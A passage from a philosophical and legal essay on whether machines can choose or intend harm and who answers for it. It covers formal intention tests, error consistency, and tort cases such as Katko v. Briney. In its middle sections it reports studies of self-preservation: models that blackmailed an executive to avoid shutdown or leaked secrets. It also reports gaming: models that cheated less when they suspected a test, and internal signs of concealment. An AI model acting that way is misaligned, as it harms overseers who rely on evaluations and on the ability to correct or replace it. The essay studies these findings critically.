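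Supervision also doesn't usually take a choice away from whoever makes it. A junior surgeon operates under the authority of a senior one and still decides where to cut. Nyholm's point is strongest where a person checks each step and could stop it, as with the chatbot's user. It is weaker for an agent like Voyager, which checks its own results and sets its own next task. Van Lier thinks future systems might count as agents in the full sense, as things that some matters are "up to". She is undecided about laboratories in which AI designs and runs the experiments. They work independently, but within such narrow limits that people could also call their work a high level of automation.

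### Whether a choice has to be conscious

Rehak also requires a moment of conscious decision and an internal representation of the situation, and says that AI systems lack both. Language models, however, do seem to have internal representations. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual artificial neurons that reliably encode positions in space and time. AI systems may well lack a moment of conscious decision, but much of what people do would also fail that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can wave an arm intentionally without planning it in advance. Anscombe argued that calling an action intentional does not attribute any extra feature to it at the time, and a moment of conscious decision would be such a feature.

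A better version of the objection requires consciousness for revising ultimate goals, not before each act. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* treats the ability to revise one's ultimate goals as the threshold for robust free will. It argues that this ability presupposes conscious experience and the attitudes that P. F. Strawson thought central to responsibility, such as resentment and gratitude. A being to which nothing mattered might calculate that an ultimate goal was hard to reach, but it would have no basis for judging that goal not worth reaching or for preferring another.

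List thinks that a being could in principle have goals, options and control without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, treats free will as a spectrum and suggests that systems which can reason about themselves may have some degree of it whether or not they are conscious. Neither shows that a system without feelings could value anything for its own sake, but most choices do not involve revising an ultimate goal. A burglar who picks the back door over the front has chosen it, even if he has never wondered whether stealing is worthwhile, and he would have chosen it in the same way if he had felt nothing while doing so.

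## Testing whether a system aims at the harm it causes

If a choice can be made without feeling, we can test whether a machine aims at the harm it causes without considering whether it has feelings. Computer scientists have proposed several formal ways to do this.

### A goal or a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's contrast between mechanical and goal-based explanation into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues, perhaps with mistakes. An observer works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be on average across many possible rules, M_d, and across many possible goals, M_g. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

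M_g / (M_g + M_d)

so goals have to predict the behaviour better than rules do.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The probability that it was an agent was almost 1 when it went straight to a balloon and almost 0 when it ran in circles. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability was 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent, even though rules explained the movement poorly. On the paper's scale, where lower is better, the rules scored 141.6 and the goals 144.1, while assuming that all four moves were equally likely would have scored 138.6.

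This test cannot settle whether the random-source robot has a goal. Its needle may follow a rule and come down at some unknown rate, or the robot may want to spare people but fail at some unknown rate. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, both explanations give the same probability to any record of strikes (1 in 1,320 for a given record with 3 strikes in 10 visitors), so the odds stay even however long the observer watches. For the formula robot, an observer who records the clock can find the rule about the eighth and ninth digits, which predicts every strike, and the probability that the robot is an agent soon falls to nearly zero. The learned-aim robot is a borderline case because "it strikes people who look away" and "it wants gasps" are about equally short and predict much the same strikes. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, also treat the thermostat as a borderline case.

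Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain why the needle robots are a difficult case for this test. A system with only one yes-or-no action behaves so simply that a goal summarises its behaviour no better than a rule does. They also object that the test uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the water as well as an agent trying to stop it would, so the test may count the rock as an agent.

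### Changing what the action does

Their own definition avoids the mistake about the rock by asking about other circumstances. An agent, for Kenton and colleagues, is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Write m for the way its actions affect the world, and π(m) for the rule it follows when it has had a chance to learn about m. Stripped of the causal graphs in which they state it, the condition is that

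π(m) ≠ π(m′)

for some change from m to m′, and that the difference disappears if the system's actions stop having any effects.

One example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for only 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. Heading right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, while heading left finds it 30 per cent of the time. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that has learned this will head left. A rock in a pipe does not adapt in this way, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

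If every visitor wore a steel thimble, the needle would not hurt them, but the random-source and formula robots would still strike 30 per cent of the time, so neither is an agent by this definition. The learned-aim robot would not adapt either, but if its makers had trained it on people with thimbles, it would have learned something else. Kenton and colleagues accept that, for learning systems in general, the training process is an agent and the finished program, with its settings frozen, usually is not. Similarly, they count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. By this test, Reben and his robot in The First Law would together be an agent, since he would presumably have chosen another tool if needles did not hurt.

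The definition works poorly when two parties have the same goal. In one of the paper's cases, a robot helps a human whose goal it shares, and the procedure for finding agents assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The procedure therefore can't be used to determine whether a harm was the robot's own choice or its owner's, even though a loyal robot is a case where we need to distinguish the two.

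The result also depends on what the investigator includes in the model. If the true goal is missing, the procedure labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal. For example, if a robot pricks people to make them gasp, an investigator who recorded the pricks but not the gasps could conclude that pricking was the goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a 2025 paper that adopts the definition, calls agency in this sense "functional" to distinguish it from agency that involves experience.

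### If the result were guaranteed anyway

Finding an agent does not settle which of its effects it was aiming at. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether the agent would still have acted if its act had made no difference to the outcome. Let a be the act, O the outcome, and E[u] the value the agent expects, given its own beliefs and preferences. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is some alternative a′ for which

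E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′, with O as a would have left it)]

In words, some other action would be at least as good if the outcome were already secure. When an agent acts for several results together, O can be a set of outcomes, but with no unnecessary members. To intend one particular result, the agent must also think it possible and like it at least as much as any other result it thinks possible.

The upgraded learned-aim robot, which estimates how a visitor will react before it moves, has beliefs and preferences that fit the formula. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to a gasp and −0.1 to moving its arm, and pricking this visitor would produce a gasp eight times in ten.

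| What happens whatever the robot does | Value of striking | Value of holding off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0 |
| The gasp, as likely as after a strike | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The prick, with any gasp it causes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The bleeding afterwards | 0.7 | 0 |

The robot intends the gasp, and the prick as a means to it. It does not intend the bleeding, because it would strike even if the finger were going to bleed anyway. So whether it aims at the harm depends on whether the harm is the prick or the wound. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem where someone diverts a trolley into a man because his body will stop it before it kills five others. The person intends only to hit the man if the model separates hitting him from killing him, but intends his death if it does not. They accept that intention depends on the model. For a robot, the natural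 model is the one its software uses, provided somebody can find out what that is.

A student who wants both good grades and the job they lead to is a harder case for the definition. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. She would still study for the grades if the job were guaranteed, but she would stop if the grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow. The smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that removes her reason to study therefore contains only the grades, so the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment, but an investigator would have to know to add it.

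They also discuss Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him drop his companion. They argue that he did not intend the act because he had no alternative by the time he let go. This verdict is right, but it follows only because the modeller has already decided that letting go was not one of the climber's options.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of a guaranteed outcome but corrects another fault in the older definition of intention. In its example, a program recommends videos and scores points when a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest score, but the program cannot cause this. The older definition wrongly implies that the program intends the user to watch only when he is asleep. The paper defines intention separately for each situation, so that an agent intends a result only where it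 believes its own action makes the difference.

They also give a version that needs no access to the agent's beliefs. Let Γ(M) be what the system does in situation M. It behaviourally intends an outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome guaranteed)

and the experimenter has guaranteed nothing superfluous. This makes it possible to test all three original needle robots. An experimenter could prick each visitor's finger with a pin just before the robot's turn. The random-source and formula robots would strike as often as before. So would the learned-aim robot, even if the pin made everyone gasp, as long as the camera picture stayed the same. None of them intends the prick by this test. Someone could try the same on Reben's robot, with enough volunteers to tell a real change from luck.

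Ward and colleagues apply the test to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, the program still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been aiming at the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

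They then told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned bananas first and continued when the user mentioned apples. This looks like an aim, though the instructions supplied it.

The test fails on a request to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had aimed to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues think it probably refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which may have helped the model recognize what it was translating or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. It is hard to tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed without also changing other things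 that affect its response.

### Consistent and scattered errors

A simpler approach is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

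For the needle robots, a prick scores 1 and a spared finger scores 0, and 0 is the right result. The random-source robot averages 0.3 on every visitor, so its squared bias is 0.09, its variance is 0.21, and its error-incoherence is 70 per cent. The learned-aim robot pricks just as many people, but its error-incoherence is only 28 per cent if, as before, it strikes 80 per cent of those who look away and 5 per cent of those who watch the needle.

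Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, errors became more scattered the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy.

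Scattered errors are hard to explain by a single aim. If a model secretly aimed at a particular wrong result, it should lean towards that result each time. A model that gives a different wrong answer on every attempt would need a different aim for each. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a bad goal. However, the models they tested date from 2025, and a wrong answer in a science quiz is very different from an injury.

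The opposite inference, from consistent error to an aim, is even weaker. A working land mine makes the same "error" every time and aims at nothing. Random variation doesn't rule out an aim either, since a poker player may bluff at random in order to win. Measuring consistency can still show where it is worth looking for an aim.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports harmful behaviour that followed a clear pattern. The researchers put language models in charge of email at an invented company. In the main version, the instructions gave the model the goal of advancing American competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it, and that the executive was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval.

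In this version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. If the right number of threats is zero, a rate of 96 per cent has an error-incoherence of only 4 per cent. When the researchers varied the pressures, some models still resorted to blackmail even though the replacement would pursue the same goal, so the threat of replacement alone was enough. In a separate scenario, a conflict of goals alone led some models to leak secret documents to a competitor. With neither pressure, the models did not blackmail anyone or leak documents.

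*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic said the models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". Anthropic attributed the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than to confusion or error, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

The comparison with the unpressured version gives some support to this description. The blackmail disappears when there is nothing for it to achieve, which is roughly the pattern Ward and colleagues' behavioural test is designed to detect. But removing the threat changes much of the story as well as the outcome, and their explosives example shows how misleading that can be. A cleaner test would keep every email and add one in which the company irrevocably cancels the shutdown.

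Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading intentions into such results. They compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to make sentences, but when he reviewed the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming also rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper comparisons and a clear theory, and describe their findings in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires.

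Critics object to the blackmail scenario in particular because its writers closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. The critics suggest testing whether alarming results depend on the story. For example, a model could be required to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavers between the two, then wavering over an order to shut down may be no more sinister.

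They also compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't thereby want to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict what the actor will do offstage. This is a serious problem for the formal tests, because a good actor would pass them in character. If the script guaranteed the gangster his money, he would put the gun away, as someone who really wanted the money would. The tests can therefore find an aim in the behaviour without showing whether it will persist in a different situation.

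The comparison with an actor is less reassuring when the email account is real. An actor knows that the gun is a prop and would stop if it were loaded. A model that kept playing its role after learning that its threats reached real people would have an aim that guided real harm. So it matters a great deal whether a model believes its situation is real.

### Machines that suspect a test

In its blackmail study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated. Because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and what it wrote may not have been what guided it. The difference is still worrying, because if the model behaves better when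 it believes it is being tested, tests will make it look safer than it is.

By late 2026, models often suspected that they were being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, cites Anthropic's own audit, in which test awareness seemed to shape a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The 96 and 43 per cent figures measure different things, because a model can consider that it is in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic says that the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2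 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicions change the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment on this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. The experiment tested Claude Fable 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did the work in a couple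 of days and calls it tentative. It does have one advantage over the blackmail figures, which is that the experimenter, not the model, determined which runs had the line.

It also partly answers a doubt that Summerfield and colleagues raise about "evaluation awareness". They point out that a model can tell transcripts of tests from other transcripts without knowing that it is being tested, just as a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is. Fable 5.2 did more than sort transcripts, because its own conduct changed. But the line may have served as a hint about what the examiners wanted, and a model could follow such a hint without wanting to deceive them.

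A machine's harm can be unpredictable to its designers because they do not know what it will believe, rather than because of chance or a long calculation. A needle robot might aim to make people gasp but spare anyone it takes for a safety inspector. Its makers could know its goal and still fail to predict a strike, because they would not know whom it would take for an inspector. If it mistook half its visitors for inspectors and struck all the others, an observer who could not tell the groups apart would calculate an error-incoherence of 50 per cent. The strikes would look random to that observer, even though the same aim and belief explained all of them.

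An experimenter could discover this by changing what the robot believes about its visitors, for example by giving some of them an inspector's badge. Researchers have also begun to look for such beliefs inside language models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes internal readings from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that suggested concealment. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursue an unrelated goal of its own.

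## Who answers for harm the maker could not foresee

Even if investigators could show what a machine was aiming at, they would still have to work out who answers for the harm. Reben accepted responsibility for his robot, although he could not predict what it would do. Some philosophers think that the makers of more advanced machines could fairly refuse responsibility. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when neither the machine nor any human can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

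### An elevator that learns

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a paper from 2004, applied the term to machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are fairly responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. The maker or user of a machine has control over what it does only if they can predict it.
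3. If a machine goes on learning while people use it, nobody can predict what it will do on a given occasion.
4. So neither the maker nor the user has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does.

The second step rests on Matthias's view that an instruction manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by setting out what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way, that person is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

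In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower learn the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias does not accept statistics as a substitute for prediction. He says that knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors.

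Matthias's responsibility gap concerns whether humans can be held responsible, so he leaves open whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence. He does not claim that the elevator chose to keep anyone waiting. Reben could therefore be excused under this argument even if the robot chooses nothing.

But the second step demands too much. The maker of the random-source robot cannot predict any individual strike, although her robot never learns. If control required such predictions, she would not be responsible for any of the pricks, and anyone could avoid blame for hurting people by adding a random source such as radium to the machine. Yet she controls how deep the needle goes, how often it strikes on average and whether the robot is switched on. If Matthias replied that she is responsible because she knows the odds, then the elevator's manufacturer should be responsible for long waits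 too, since it also knows roughly how often they occur.

Learning can still make a difference by producing a kind of harm the maker never considered. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Sony might not have thought of galloping, but it could surely have foreseen that a robot moving around a home might knock a child over.

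### A drone that bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow finds a gap for a different reason. He imagines a military aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wants revenge for the destruction of other robots. It has not misidentified the soldiers or misunderstood its orders.

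Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but orders influence the aircraft's decisions without determining them. Sparrow thinks the machine could be responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. Its suffering would have to matter to us as a person's does, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent.

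He also holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. An army that uses such weapons must either fail to meet this condition or blame officers for decisions they did not control. He concludes that using them would be unethical.

Sparrow expects autonomous machines to be hard to predict, but unlike Reben he does not think unpredictability makes them autonomous. "Mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy," he writes, because an autonomous machine acts on reasons that depend on its own beliefs and desires. He points out that armies expect smart weapons to hit the right targets more reliably than dumb ones. If autonomy were only unpredictability, weapons would become less reliable as they became more autonomous.

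Matthias excuses the makers because of what they do not know, while Sparrow excuses them because the machine decides. Sparrow's reason depends on his explicit premise that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for the act. This is hard to accept, because a hired killer acts autonomously and the client is still guilty. Sparrow could reply that the client wanted the death, whereas the officer did not want anyone to bomb prisoners. But an officer who sends out a soldier known to shoot prisoners shares the blame for the next shooting, even if he hoped it would not happen and the soldier acted freely.

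### Children, dogs and genuine decisions

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that something can decide without being responsible. Child soldiers make a wide range of decisions, and the adults who command them do not fully control them, but the children cannot grasp the full moral meaning of what they do. He places them between full moral agents and things with so little autonomy that they can only be causes of harm. Sparrow finds it easy to imagine machines reaching this middle zone but difficult to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

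Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for them. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, also by Robillard, assigns responsibility according to whether the weapon is a genuine agent. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have known about the harm and could have acted differently, and harm that no one could have foreseen is an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If it is, the weapon is responsible in proportion to its autonomy, but it may also have rights, and sending it to fight our wars might seriously wrong it.

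Children and animals are a problem for this argument. A toddler who hears "no" and bites anyway has made a decision, though few people would blame her for it. A dog that leaves its own bowl to eat from another dog's has also made a choice. Robillard describes a genuine agent as something that can guide itself by moral and other reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. These do not always occur together, since a newborn has rights long before it can guide itself by reasons. If Robillard reserved "genuine decision" for responsible agents, his claim would be true by definition and would leave open whether a machine can settle on a target the way a toddler settles on biting.

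There does seem to be a middle zone, but it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible for harm done by someone in it. When a child soldier kills civilians, most people blame the adults who armed the child. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses this example against Sparrow. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon, like one who sends out a child soldier, knows that it might do something terrible and that he might be unable to prevent it. Robillard also seems right that belief in a responsibility gap could do damage, because it gives designers an excuse not to ask whether they were at fault.

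Reben thought responsibility would be harder to place when many people and corporations build a system together. This is a separate difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The handbook chapter illustrates it with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the ship's designers had not fitted lights that could have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to say how responsible each of them was.

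### Knowingly taking the risk

The same chapter contains a more direct answer to Matthias. A man who knows he has epilepsy drives a car, has a seizure and badly injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her and could not have predicted the seizure. Most people would still hold him responsible, because he knew a seizure might happen and chose to drive. According to the chapter, the user of an autonomous car or weapon is in a similar position. Nobody can predict when or where the machine will go wrong, but the kinds of accident it may cause are limited, and the user knows or ought to know them. Even on the chapter's view, there may still be a responsibility gap if the consequences really were unforeseeable.

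The driver seems responsible for the injury although he had lost control of the car, which counts against step 1 of Matthias's argument. But knowing about a risk does not always make someone blameworthy for taking it. Matthias also describes a program that checks patients for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means it raises more false alarms. They know that some healthy patients will go through weeks of fear and expense, but not which ones. If the alternative is no diagnosis, releasing the program is reasonable, and it would be unfair to blame the designers for each false alarm.

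*Responsibility Gaps* describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch in which the leading theories of responsibility allow us to assign less of it than our firm intuitions demand. By this definition, an unavoidable false alarm leaves no gap, because few people feel that anyone has to take the blame for it. The bombing of the surrendering soldiers would leave one if no human was at fault, because almost everyone feels that somebody must answer for it.

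Reben is in a weaker position than the designers of the cancer program, because he built his robot to prick people and so knew that it would. If he had secretly fitted it to a public door handle, not knowing whose hand it would prick would have been no defense. His ignorance would have made things worse, since he could not have spared a child or someone with a bleeding disorder. Reben can be excused for the real robot because the injury is tiny and people offer their fingers knowing about the needle. Neither reason depends on whether he can predict what the robot will do.

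### The kind of harm and the occasion

Courts have long dealt with harm that nobody could have predicted in detail. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was of a foreseeable kind. They don't have to show that the defendant could have foreseen when or exactly how the injury would happen.

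In two British rulings, liability depended on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour, welding sparks set it alight, and the fire burned a wharf. The Privy Council rejected the claim for the fire because, on the evidence before it, the ship's engineers could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were exploring, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps within reach of children.

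By this standard, the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each of the random-source robot's strikes would be no defence for its maker, because she can foresee punctured fingers. The learned-aim robot is a harder case if its training also adjusts the depth of the strike and it cuts a tendon. A court could call the harm "injury from a needle", which was foreseeable, or "a severed tendon", which perhaps was not. The rule does not specify how broadly to describe the harm, so lawyers on each side would argue for the description that helps their client. Matthias's argument is strongest in law in cases like this, which are far fewer than the ones he had in mind.

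### When somebody else's choice breaks the chain

A maker could also argue that the machine's act was its own choice and not a consequence of anything the maker did. The law sometimes accepts this kind of argument about human beings. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong guide, explains that a defendant whose wrongdoing was a factual cause of an injury may still escape liability if a new, independent event breaks the chain of causation.

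The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of when another person's act breaks the chain of causation. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* summarises it as requiring a "free, voluntary and informed act". In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for an acquaintance, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an adult who knew what he was taking and freely took it. In an earlier case, a man called Pagett used a girl as a human shield against armed police, and an officer aiming at him shot her dead. The officer's shot did not break the chain because he was responding to Pagett's attack and doing his duty.

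The rule fits ordinary judgments fairly well. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds that psychological experiments support both of Hart and Honoré's main principles, one about choice and the other about how abnormal an event is.

The drone's programmers probably could not use the rule to escape responsibility by arguing that the surrendering soldiers died because of a free, voluntary and informed act by the drone, for at least three reasons. First, few machines come close to meeting that description. The First Law, for example, has no information about the person it pricks except that a finger is present.

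Second, a choice by someone who is not responsible does not usually break the chain of causation. An adult who sends a six-year-old into a shop to steal is guilty of the theft, even if the child decides which sweets to take. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. A machine in Sparrow's middle zone would be in much the same position, so courts can accept that the machine decides and still hold a human responsible.

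Third, even a responsible person's free act does not always relieve the defendant of liability, particularly if the defendant's job was to guard against that act. In 1962, boys from a youth prison were on a working trip to an English island. After their guards went to bed, the boys took a yacht and damaged another with it. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the government could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, although the boys had chosen to escape. Someone who releases a powerful machine knowing that it may act badly seems to owe at least as much care.

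According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "agency" in legal discussions of causation can extend beyond people to companies, animals, motor vehicles and fire. Calling a machine the agency that did the damage therefore doesn't free the person behind it from responsibility, any more than calling a fire the cause frees whoever lit it.

### The shotgun in the farmhouse

The old cases that most resemble Reben's robot involve spring guns, which fire at whoever disturbs a wire or string. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into for about ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but Bertha persuaded him to lower it to the legs. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened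 the door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict.

The Brineys did not know who would open the door, or when, or whether anyone would, but the court still held them liable. It relied on the rule that landowners may not do with a mechanical device what they could not lawfully do in person. It also quoted a US Supreme Court opinion that an owner who sets a spring gun is no more justified "than if he had held the gun and fired it". Edward testified that he had not intended to injure anyone, though he did not explain why he had loaded the gun. Justice Larson dissented because he thought the jury should have had to determine what the couple intended.

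A spring gun that ran the formula robot's software and fired at only three intruders in ten would presumably have led to the same verdict. The Brineys would still have set the gun to injure intruders, and the software would only have delayed finding out who was hurt. A gun that could recognise burglars would not have helped them either, because Katko was a burglar. They lost because they could not lawfully have shot him to protect some jars, even if they had been in the room.

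*The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) explains why the law is suspicious of such devices. A person guarding a house can give a warning and use only as much force as an intruder calls for. A spring gun cannot tell a lawful visitor from a thief, and even a watchdog recognises only the most frequent visitors. Owners should therefore expect these methods to hurt people they have no right to hurt. But Bohlen and Burns accept barbed wire and broken glass on walls, because the injuries are slight and people can usually see them or know to expect them. Reben's robot is more like barbed wire than a spring gun in this respect, though it does not keep anyone out.

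Some places punish people who set spring guns as well as making them pay damages. The Iowa Legislature's *Spring guns and traps* (2015) makes it a crime to set a gun or trap that is intended for a person and can cause serious injury. Meyerowitz's *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (2019) connects the Briney case with robots that guard buildings. The comparison works well for a robot that its owner armed to shoot burglars, but less well for one that was bought to patrol and raise the alarm and learned by itself to ram people. The owner of the patrol robot did not arrange for anyone to be hurt, so the claim would have to depend on carelessness or a defect in the robot.

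### Owners of animals

The law on animals deals with creatures that plainly have aims of their own and that their owners cannot always predict. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does, however carefully they kept it. For a dog, the rule applied only if the owner knew that this particular dog was dangerous. Some places have dropped that requirement. In California, owners are liable for a bite even if the dog had never shown any sign of viciousness.

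Lawyers call this strict liability, because the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. It deals with the practical side of Matthias's problem without answering his argument. He says it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and he makes no general distinction between moral and legal responsibility. But making the dog's owner pay does not have to express blame. It can simply mean that the person who keeps a dog for their own benefit, rather than the passer-by it bites, should pay for the injury.

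None of these rules requires a court to decide whether the dog chose to bite. The owner would owe just as much even if an expert on animal minds testified that the dog had weighed biting against running away.

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the website gave the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

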